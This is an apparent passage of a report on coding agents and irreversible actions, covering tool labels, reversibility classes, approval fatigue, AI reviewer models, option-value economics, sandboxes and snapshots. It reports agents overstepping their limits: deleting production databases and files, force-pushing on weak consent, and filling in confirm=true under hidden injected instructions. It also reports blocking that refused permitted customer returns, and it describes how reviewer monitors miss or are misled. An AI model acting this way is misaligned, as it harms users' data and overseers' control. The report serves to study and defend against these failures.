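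A general shell tool has one label for every command, so the label can't distinguish between the web shop's three commands. If the developer turned each command into a separate tool, the maker of the comparison tool might well label it read-only, since Prisma called `migrate diff` "a read-only command" when announcing it. The test tool would probably be labeled harmless too, and the tool that deletes `build` destructive. These labels would be reasonable on the maker's computer, but here they would stop only the deletion of `build`, which is the harmless command.

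Most tools don't have an informative "destructive" label. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools from MCP's official registry. The "destructive" field was filled in for 65.8% of them, but it is meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only. Only 12.9% had a meaningful value, and makers had marked just 3.1% as destructive.

Programs often ignore the labels too. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits for running agents. By default, 32 called MCP tools without an approval step, and in 39 a destructive label made no difference.

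Some tools ask for confirmation themselves, but this often fails. Yao and colleagues describe a database-deletion tool that asks the user to confirm through the agent's program. If the program can't display the question, the tool deletes the database anyway. Other tools require an extra argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model can fill in itself. In tests with hidden instructions to delete a note, models filled in the argument in 127 of 169 attempted deletions, although the instructions hadn't mentioned it.

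Yao and colleagues then paired 269 destructive tools with 25 of the applications. In an estimated 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without a person's approval. If every application asked for approval unless a tool's label marked it as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. In those remaining pairs, the labels seem to present destructive tools as safe. But among harmless tools that looked destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

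### The Reversibility Classes study

One problem is that a "destructive" label doesn't cover who could repair the damage, or how. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes that do. The table shows the classes, the draft labels for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, and how often Sufi agreed with those labels when reviewing a sample.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools | Sufi agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
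| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known action makes up for the effect at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 | 11 of 33 |
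| R4, irreversible | Disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act alone | 115 | 30 of 34 |

A tool's class can depend on its arguments. Waghmare and Sufi recommend lowering the class only when a command matches a narrowly defined safe form. It isn't enough that a dangerous word is missing or that a database query starts with `SELECT`. A tool that nobody has classified normally gets R4. A general shell tool would presumably get R4 too, so the system would ask the developer about all three of the web shop's commands unless someone wrote narrower rules. The developer would then have to notice that two of them pointed at production.

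Waghmare and Sufi translated the makers' labels into their own classes for the 481 tools that had comparable labels. The translated class differed from the one they had assigned for 118 tools. It was stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33. All 13 comparable R2 tools were among the 118, because MCP's labels can't express compensation.

The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different policies would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, an attacker's hidden instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. A policy of asking before any action that writes data would have paused 18 of those 29 actions for approval, while the researchers' system would have paused all 29. Once an agent has read any data, their system treats every action that could send data to an unapproved destination as R4. It caught the 11 extra cases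 only because it counts visits to web pages as possible leaks.

The extra coverage added almost no prompts. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the researchers' system would have prompted the user 1,904 times and the simple policy 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each. A policy that prompted only for severe actions needed 1,087 prompts but stopped just 9 of the 29. The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and involved tasks such as banking and airline bookings, not programming. Nobody approved or refused anything, so the replay can't show how much harm the prompts would have prevented.

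Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether documented ways of undoing an action work. In the text-file tests, restoring a snapshot erased another person's later edits. A more cautious version, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, protected the later work in all eight cases but left the agent's edit in place. If the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, it blocked the edit.

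Git behaved similarly. The usual way to undo a commit, a soft reset, moves the branch back and leaves the files alone. It restored everything the researchers measured after an ordinary commit, but there were exceptions:

- If the commit had completed a merge, the reset didn't bring back Git's record that a merge was in progress.
- If a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, stepping back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's.
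- If an agent unstaged a partly staged file, adding the file again staged the newer working version instead of the original one.

In SQLite, dropping a table to undo its creation could erase a row that someone had added since. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted the undo as a success. The researchers ran each Git and SQLite scenario on only two small examples, but one example is enough to show that an undo can fail.

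The labels are the weakest part of the study. The researchers drafted them with an AI's help, and in the review Sufi, a coauthor, mostly approved AI-suggested ratings in batches. The comparison, which found 75 matches out of 148, was therefore partly between two sets of AI suggestions. The sample also deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the overall rate of agreement would probably be higher across all 536. Still, Sufi rated 30 of the 31 R1 tools as harder to undo than the draft did. Mistakes in R1 matter most because it is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. In the 118 cases where the study's labels differ from the makers' labels, either set may be wrong.

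### Searching for a way back first

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a different approach, in which a program searches for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. It works like this:

1. For each tool that changes data, a person writes down in advance which tool can undo it, under what conditions and with what loss.
2. When the agent proposes one or more actions, POLAR checks these entries against the current data and works backwards, looking for an undo step for each action.
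3. Each undo step *u* gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1. An exact undo gets *w*, the person's confidence in the entry. An undo that depends on a condition gets *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation gets *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* represents the loss. Irreversible actions and effects on outsiders get 0.
4. The whole sequence π gets the score of its weakest step, φ(π) = min φ(*u*). POLAR refuses if it can't find a complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

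Suppose the web shop's agent wants to cancel an order and e-mail the customer. If *w* is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, undoing the cancellation scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which passes. The e-mail scores 0, so the whole sequence scores 0 and POLAR refuses it. POLAR doesn't test the undo steps, so even a high score doesn't guarantee that they would work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The airline had the largest gains, with four models improving by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the shop, five of the six models did worse, and the largest model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop tests, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request.

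Even the airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed so many entries that POLAR refused almost every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak models may make fewer mistakes when they can't do much. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody seems to have tested POLAR on coding agents.

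### Why people approve almost everything

When a permission system can't decide whether to allow a command, it usually asks the user. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 post. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also approves about 99% of requests.

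In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

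This decline is called approval fatigue. After approving dozens of harmless commands, people stop reading the prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless developers are. But other studies also suggest that people often skip reviewing commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Zhong and colleagues found that users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 incident reports they examined.

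*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines rather than growing trust. A history of approvals is therefore weak evidence of what the user would allow. But according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often, so experience doesn't simply make people careless.

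Many prompts also give people little information for judging a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show just the raw command on one line. For the web shop, the prompt would show `npm test` but not the address of the database. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans over taste, but they seem to pay more attention when they can see what the agent intends.

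### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, this is now how interactive Claude Code sessions start unless someone changes the setting. As Anthropic described it when auto mode was new, a review works like this:

1. Claude Code lets read-only tools and edits to project files through without a review.
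2. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might talk it into approving, or the commands' output, which might contain hidden instructions.
3. The reviewer makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If it blocks the action, it considers the same information again, this time with written reasoning, and can change the decision.
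5. If the action stays blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

This system would probably do better on the web shop's commands than the others. The `migrate diff` command contains both the shadow option and `$PROD`, so a model that knows Prisma has enough information to block it. It would probably allow `rm -rf build`. But it would probably also allow `npm test`, because nothing in those two words or in a request to fix a bug suggests that production is at risk. Nobody has published a test of these exact commands, so these predictions are guesses.

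OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer should deny, among other things, destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. The reviewer checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox. By default the sandbox has no network access, so `npm test` couldn't reach a remote production database from there. If the tests failed and the agent asked to run them outside the sandbox, the reviewer would have to decide whether to allow it.

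When Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. For instance, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push.

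Auto mode did much better than the paid testers in the experiment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that auto mode missed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose different modes for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap.

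Despite the testers' poor results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This can make sense if people see only a few such prompts and have time to read them.

For OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer denied the agent's action in 90.3% of invented cases where the agent went too far. This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the cases were different. The researchers also found during testing that the reviewer could be misled, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

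A tool can also give its reviewer facts that a command leaves out. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, auto mode now shows its reviewer the repository's current status, including any uncommitted work. A similar check of the database's address before `npm test` would have helped the web shop. But auto mode's default exceptions let an agent install packages that the project already lists, which could include a made-up name that an attacker had registered and an earlier session had added.

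### When the reviewer doesn't know the limits of the task

An independent test found far more mistakes than the companies' own tests did. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). These tasks deliberately leave unclear what the agent may touch. The reviewers approved 54% of unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions, and the study found no significant evidence that the reviewers could tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones.

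The main reason was missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that they meant only their own. The agent tried to delete someone else's, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Calling these errors of judgement seems harsh, though a careful colleague might have asked before acting.

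Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Unauthorized actions approved, without and with limits | Authorized actions blocked, without and with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. They also helped the agents themselves, none of which proposed an unauthorized action when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated. Using a stronger reviewing model without stating the limits didn't reliably help.

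A reviewer also needs to know what a command will act on. In a separate comparison using a common review procedure, Yang and colleagues told the reviewing models the limits but withheld the output of earlier commands. The models approved 60% of unauthorized job cancellations, because many of those commands contained only an ID number. When the models could also see that output, they approved 4%. For the web shop, a rule that tests may use only practice databases would help little if the reviewer couldn't see which database `.env` listed.

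Codex's remaining mistakes included treating reversible actions as if they were permitted. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorization but approved 16 of them anyway. For 15 of the 16, its reasons included that the action was reversible, limited or small.

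## What should an agent do when it cannot tell whether a command is reversible?

Both the agent that proposes a command and the reviewer that approves it may wrongly believe it is reversible. But the agent can usually find out more before running it. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes and how much harm it is likely to prevent.

### When a check is worth its cost

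The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the command causes an irreversible loss.
- *L* is the size of that loss.
- *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the danger and prevent the loss.
- *c* is the cost of the check, including any delay.

If a command has probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, the average loss without a check is *p* × *L*. A check that prevents a share *d* of that loss is worth running when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, the effort the check takes.

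Suppose the web shop's agent is about to run `npm test`, and there is one chance in 2,000 that the tests will wipe order records worth $50,000. Finding out which database the tests use costs $1 and would prevent 90% of such accidents. The check saves 1/2,000 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $22.50 on average, so the agent should make it. If the chance of a loss were one in a million, the check would save only 4.5 cents on average and wouldn't be worth $1. The check is worth making when the chance of a loss is greater than one in 45,000.

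These numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have measured *p* for ordinary commands. A one-in-2,000 risk per run adds up for an agent that works all day. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 39%. With the check, it falls to about 5%.

Real runs often aren't independent, because they use the same settings. If `.env` lists a practice database and nobody changes anything, the thousandth test run is as safe as the first. If it lists production, the first run does the damage. The agent can therefore check once before the first run, then again whenever the settings, the folder or the test code changes.

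The rule also treats a small chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to losing $25 for certain. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should check even when checking costs slightly more than it saves on average, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

### When the agent misjudges the chance

An agent will rarely know *p*, and its best guess can be badly misleading. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that this is an ordinary project, where the risk is one in a million, and a 10% chance that someone has left production credentials accessible, which raises the risk to one in 100. For a single run, the right *p* is the weighted average, about one in 1,000, and the check saves about $45. Nearly all of that saving comes from the less likely case, so an agent that considered only the likelier one would skip the check.

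A history of safe runs doesn't help much either. After *n* runs without an accident, the developer can be 95% confident only that the risk per run is below about 3/*n*, so a thousand safe runs are compatible with a risk of one in 400. To show that the risk is below the break-even point of one in 45,000, the developer would need about 135,000 safe runs under the same conditions. The developer could much more easily establish that the tests can't reach production.

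The worst case is an agent that has misunderstood the command. Wisp's agent described its checks as read-only just before it wiped the database, so it would presumably have estimated *p* to be near zero and skipped any check that took any effort. The easiest checks therefore shouldn't depend on the agent's estimate. The program that runs the agent could require them whenever a command has access to something valuable.

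The agent can also overestimate *d*. Reading `phpunit.xml`, for example, would have done almost nothing to prevent the Laravel accidents caused by saved settings.

### The value of waiting

Economists studied a similar decision in the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on wild land before knowing its value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty can be a reason to restrict such projects. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. When a decision is irreversible, the chance of getting better information later strengthens the case for waiting, an idea known as the irreversibility effect.

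Suppose the web shop's agent finds a table called `orders_2019` that has no backup. Deleting it would be worth $20 today, because the agent could finish its work, and another $20 from tomorrow on. There is a 10% chance that the accountant still needs the table, in which case keeping it is worth $300. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The accountant will be back tomorrow. The agent has three options:

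- Deleting the table today is worth $20 + $20 = $40.
- Keeping it for good without asking is worth 0.1 × $300 = $30 on average.
- Waiting for the accountant's answer is worth 0.1 × $300 + 0.9 × $20 = $48, because the agent keeps the table if it matters and deletes it tomorrow if it doesn't.

An agent that compared only the first two options would delete the table, but waiting is better than either. Being able to use the answer raises the value of keeping the table today from $30 to $48. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, would call this $18 increase the quasi-option value, but OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the term for the $8 gain over the best immediate choice. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, draws roughly this distinction, between the value of learning once the resource has been preserved and the net value of preserving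 it.

The $8 matters more to the agent because it is the most the answer is worth. If reaching the accountant costs more than that, the agent should delete the table now. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for business investment, that firms should commit only when waiting costs more than the information it is expected to bring is worth. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that people should count the lost flexibility as a cost, not that irreversible actions are always wrong.

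Waiting also brings no benefit if the ignorance can't be resolved, as the OECD notes. If the accountant has left and nobody else knows what the table is for, waiting until tomorrow only postpones the same guess. An agent gains nothing by pausing for a minute and then running the command without looking anything up.

Sometimes waiting does harm. The OECD's example is climate policy, where spending money too early may be irreversible, but so may the warming that happens during a delay. An agent could face a similar choice if a faulty program were double-charging a shop's customers every minute. Stopping the program might lose some queued orders, but spending an hour asking about them would allow another hour of wrong charges.

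Some information comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for taking at least part of an irreversible action, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is any oil. A coding agent can often do better by running the command on a copy.

The irreversibility effect is most certain to hold for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to drop a table. Economists have long argued about when it holds for choices of degree. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that it holds widely and that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

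### When reversibility itself is uncertain

In the example of the old table, the agent at least knew that the deletion would be permanent. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, also considers a decision-maker who doesn't know whether a change is reversible. Let *X* be the amount of change to make now. If the benefits show diminishing returns, the best amounts satisfy

*X*(irreversible) ≤ *X*(unknown) ≤ *X*(reversible).

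The best amount also falls as the chance of irreversibility rises. This supports caution, but not assuming that every unknown change is permanent, which would mean always choosing the amount on the left.

When a job comes in pieces, an agent can test whether it is reversible on one piece first. If it has to delete 10,000 old invoices from cloud storage and doesn't know whether the storage keeps deleted files, it could delete one unimportant invoice and try to restore it. If that fails, only one file is lost. A single `DROP TABLE` can't be divided, so the agent would have to try it on a copy of the database.

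Mäler also finds that the argument changes if someone can restore the earlier state at a cost. In one version of the model, where the cost is proportional to the amount restored, the prospect of better information can justify a larger first step, provided the step is small to begin with. So an agent has less reason to wait before an action it can cheaply compensate for, such as creating a test order it can cancel for a small fee.

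### Earlier ways of measuring reversibility

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, have tried to build this caution into the reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty for side effects, weighted by a number β, from the reward. With a suitable β, the program walks around a vase instead of breaking it. It still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, which a flat ban on irreversible actions would not allow.

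A simple penalty would ask whether the program can still get back to some baseline state, such as the one it would be in if it had done nothing. But the answer is equally "no" after breaking one vase or a hundred, so once the first is broken there is no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states are now out of reach:

penalty = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(now; *s*), 0)

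Here *S* is the set of all possible states, |*S*| is the number of states, and the sum is over every state *s* in *S*. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*; *s*) is 1 if the program can get from state *x* to state *s*, and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a folder contains three files that the agent can delete but can't recreate. Each file can be present or absent, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. After it deletes one file, it can no longer reach four of them, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it deletes all three, it can no longer reach seven, so the penalty is 7/8. The simple penalty would be 1 in both cases.

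The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant in which a person eats a dish of sushi when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. Eating is irreversible, so when the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, their program took the sushi off the belt to stop the person eating it. The program did not do this when they instead compared each state with what would have happened if it had skipped only its last action. A coding agent that uses the starting state as its baseline might likewise block new orders to keep a shop's database unchanged.

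Relative reachability worked well in these tiny worlds, but its exact form requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impossible for a real computer system. It also requires knowing where each action leads, and an agent can't know that if it can't tell which database it is connected to. The basic formula also gives every state the same weight, so permanently losing a cache file would count as much as permanently losing a file of orders. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, which people could help the program learn.

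Another method, which Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), learns reversibility from experience without hand-labeled examples. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it as training a program to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. For example, a vase often goes from whole to broken but never back, so breaking it looks irreversible.

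This method could go badly wrong for coding agents. An agent trained in disposable environments would see test databases emptied and refilled thousands of times, and might learn that emptying a database is reversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) notes that the method also applies one threshold to every kind of action and looks only at a fixed stretch of time, so it can miss a slow recovery. PocketOS got its data back more than 30 hours after the deletion. A program that looked only an hour ahead would have classified the loss as permanent.

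*When to Ask for Help* also describes a program that checks whether it already seems to be in an irreversible state. That is useful for a robot stuck in a corner, but it comes too late to stop a command from destroying a database.

Zhai and colleagues measure a whole task instead of a single action. Their reversibility ratio is the share of the available tools whose actions either change nothing or can be exactly undone:

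ρ = (tools that change nothing + exactly reversible tools) / all available tools

If an agent can read files, query a database, edit files with saved copies and send e-mail, ρ is 3/4. The agent can calculate this before it starts, but the ratio doesn't measure how often it will use each tool. Zhai and colleagues say that in a run of *n* actions, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* on average will cause unavoidable losses if the user changes the request, which would be 25 of every 100 actions. That result doesn't follow without an assumption about how often the agent uses each tool, because it might send only one e-mail in those 100 actions, or none.

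The ratio is even less useful for an agent with one shell tool, because `ls` and `rm` would have to share a class. One of the class names is also misleading. Zhai and colleagues call actions that change nothing "idempotent", which they formally define as having the same effect when done twice as when done once. They clearly mean harmless reads, but `DROP TABLE IF EXISTS orders` also fits the formal definition.

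Their practical advice, which is better than the ratio, is to change the tools so that more actions are reversible and to arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last. The web shop's agent could write and test all its code before it touches the old table, and the accountant may have replied by then.

### An order of checks

None of these measures tells an agent whether a particular command is safe, so it has to investigate. Suppose the developer asks it to clear out abandoned shopping carts, and the project contains a script for this, `npm run cleanup`, that the agent has never seen. It could check the following things in order:

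1. *What will the command act on?* The agent opens `package.json`, finds the file that `cleanup` runs and reads it. The script deletes old carts from whichever database `DATABASE_URL` points to. The agent then finds the actual value as the script will see it, and prints only the server and database name so that the password doesn't end up in the conversation. For a deletion of files, it would work out the full path and look for links that lead elsewhere.

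2. *Which credentials will it use?* An account that can only read tables makes the script almost harmless, while an owner's account lets it do anything. The agent also looks for other live keys, since the script may e-mail customers about their carts.

3. *What does the documentation say?* For a published tool, the agent reads the manual for the installed version, including the options it plans to use. Documentation can be incomplete, as Prisma's was for `migrate diff`. For a project's own script, the code is better evidence than a comment that calls it safe.

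4. *Is there a dry run, and can the agent trust it?* A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. `git clean -n`, for example, lists the files that `git clean` would delete.

5. *Can the agent save the state first?* If so, it makes a copy of the carts and confirms that the copy is complete before running the script.

6. *Does anything important remain unclear?* If so, the agent asks a person and includes what it has found.

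An agent should trust a dry run only if the documentation or the code shows that it changes nothing. If the agent types `npm run cleanup --dry-run`, npm treats `--dry-run` as its own option and runs the script as usual. The agent has to type `npm run cleanup -- --dry-run` to pass the option to the script, and a script that doesn't check for the option will ignore it and carry out the cleanup anyway. Running an unfamiliar script with `--help` carries the same risk. Even a genuine dry run can execute some commands. For example, `make -n` prints the commands that the build tool Make would run, but it still executes any line that its author marked with a plus sign.

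An agent has to save the state before it runs the command because the usual way to undo the command may not exist afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that changes rows in an SQLite database. The tool committed each change before it replied, so a later rollback had nothing to cancel. When the researchers had saved the old values, they could restore them in both test cases. They could also restore them safely after someone had edited a different row.

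Waghmare and Sufi don't allow a saved file to justify a payment, a change of access rights or a disclosure, so a copy of the carts wouldn't be enough if the script also e-mails their owners.

To let the developer answer in a few seconds, the final question should include the facts that the command leaves out, such as "This will permanently delete 312 carts from `shop_production`. I have saved a copy of the carts, but the script also e-mails their owners."

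The agent doesn't always need all six checks. In the earlier example, the average loss was $25 before any check. A check that catches 90% of accidents reduces that to $2.50. A second check that catches 90% of the rest saves another $2.25, so it is still worth spending $1 on, but a third would save only 22.5 cents. These figures assume that the checks fail independently, which isn't true of two checks that read the same outdated settings file. If the agent finds at the first step that the database is a disposable copy, and at the second that the script has no other live keys, it can run the script without the remaining checks.

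The order puts quick checks first and asking a person last, but nobody seems to have tested it against other orders. The agent should also run the command soon after the checks, because someone could change `.env` in between.

### Should an agent treat the unknown as irreversible?

A common safety rule is to treat any unknown action as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's system does with unclassified tools. This rule would have prevented many of the accidents described so far, at least where the system identified the command as unknown. But it can also block a lot of useful work.

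Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, including 770 ordinary ones that had originally succeeded. Under their system, only 119 of those 770 would have finished without asking for approval, even though the researchers had classified the tools beforehand. Saving copies removed only one prompt from all the ordinary runs, because only 15 recorded actions qualified and 14 of those were in runs under attack. All 15 were additions to files. Coding agents edit files much more often, so saved copies would probably spare them more prompts.

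The experiments by Kang and colleagues come closer to testing the rule, because their program blocks any change it can't find a good enough way to undo. Blocking especially hurt Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score without it. The model's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on airline tasks, from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks and from 0.327 to 0.267 on telecom tasks. Several weaker models improved on the airline tasks with blocking, so blanket refusal may hurt a capable agent more than a weak one.

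If the agent asks a person instead of refusing, the work can continue, but approval fatigue makes each prompt less valuable. Suppose *p* is again one in 2,000 and *L* is $50,000. If people refuse dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did early in a session (*d* = 0.17), a prompt saves $4.25 on average. If they refuse as rarely as the testers did after 50 or more prompts (*d* = 0.05), it saves only $1.25. Two minutes of a programmer's time could easily cost more than that, though real developers may be more careful than the testers.

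An agent that cannot tell whether a command is reversible should assume by default that it could do permanent damage until it has checked the command's target and credentials, which it can usually do without asking anyone. If the command can reach only a disposable copy, and no live keys or outside services, the agent can run it without fully understanding it. If the command can reach something valuable and its effect is still unclear, the agent should finish the rest of the task and then ask. If nobody answers, it should leave the command unrun and report that the step is not done.

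The agent should record which version of the `cleanup` script it checked and which database the script used, and check again if either changes, rather than assume that `cleanup` is always safe.

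## How can a wrong command be made recoverable?

Some wrong commands will get past every check, so developers have to prepare for them. They can limit what a command can reach and keep copies of whatever it might change. They shouldn't rely on the agent to repair the damage, because it may still misunderstand what happened. Vanlightly describes how the Gemini CLI user whose files had vanished asked the agent to put them back. The agent still assumed the files were in a folder that had never existed, and could only apologize and keep trying. Vanlightly suggests that recovery may have to depend on people and systems outside the agent.

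### Limiting what a command can reach

A file sandbox limits which files a command can change. Claude Code users set one up by running `/sandbox` and choosing a mode. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. This would probably have stopped the agent that ran `rm -rf ~` from emptying the home folder. It would not protect a colleague's settings file in `build`, because `build` is inside the working folder. The sandbox also doesn't run natively on Windows, where an agent deleted 48,218 files by following junctions.

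Codex's default sandbox blocks network access and typically confines the agent to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Many secrets leak when a command only reads files. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can read the whole computer by default, except for certain directories. Codex users can make specific files unreadable, which is useful for a `.env` file the agent doesn't need.

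Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Without network limits, a command that reads a key can send it away. Without file limits, a command can escape the sandbox and gain network access. Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new internet domain or, in auto mode, has the agent name the domain for the reviewing model. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's setup for its own staff, which has a list of expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Data can still be sent to approved sites, however. The Nx attackers uploaded stolen data to GitHub, a site most developers would approve.

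A sandbox that allows a database connection can't block destructive commands sent over it, either. Tianzhou (2026) points out in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* that this kind of sandbox detects only a connection to port 5432, PostgreSQL's usual port, so it can't distinguish a harmless `SELECT` from a `DROP TABLE`.

A read-only database account generally can't drop tables, though it can still expose every customer's address. A credential that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who steals it and tries it the next day, but it doesn't prevent fast mistakes such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

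A separate production account is stronger, because the agent's keys don't work there. When Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, previews, tests and production all ran on one database. Replit separated development from production within days. However, one forgotten production key defeats the separation, as the one in a `.env` file did at Wisp. Tianzhou recommends keeping the production password in a separate program that checks the agent's SQL and rejects destructive statements. Tianzhou's company sells such a program, but the advice is sound whoever supplies the program.

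### Snapshots, delays and backups

None of those limits bring anything back. For that, someone needs a copy from before the command.

Most Claude Code users already have copies of some files in its checkpoints, but Anthropic says these track only edits made with Claude's file-editing tools. If the agent runs `rm -rf build` in the shell, rewinding doesn't restore the folder. Rewinding also skips symbolic links and most edits by subagents (helper agents that Claude starts). Claude Code keeps the copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints and normally deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

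*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a system that makes the copies in a separate process, which the agent can't alter. Before an action overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves the old contents so that the user can restore them with a command. The general design also calls for a copy before database writes, but the description of the working program doesn't list database writes. Parallax also checks only the command that starts a script, not the script's contents, so it presumably can't identify which files to save before `python cleanup.py` runs.

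Fokou tested Parallax by feeding it 280 harmful actions directly, as if an attacker controlled the agent. Parallax blocked 277 of them and none of 50 ordinary actions. Fokou had added rules after earlier tests exposed gaps, so the system would probably do worse on new attacks. The tests measured only blocking, and Fokou reports no results on how well Chronicle restores anything.

A snapshot can also leave out the Git history. *AgentRewind* (2026), another system for undoing an agent's work, doesn't copy the workspace's top-level `.git` folder. A rewind restores the files but leaves the agent's commits and resets in place, so the files and the history no longer match.

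Restoring an ordinary file-system snapshot can destroy evidence too, because it discards everything that happened after the snapshot was taken. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by keeping the history in a journal, separate from the current files. A user can then return to an earlier state and still find out what went wrong.

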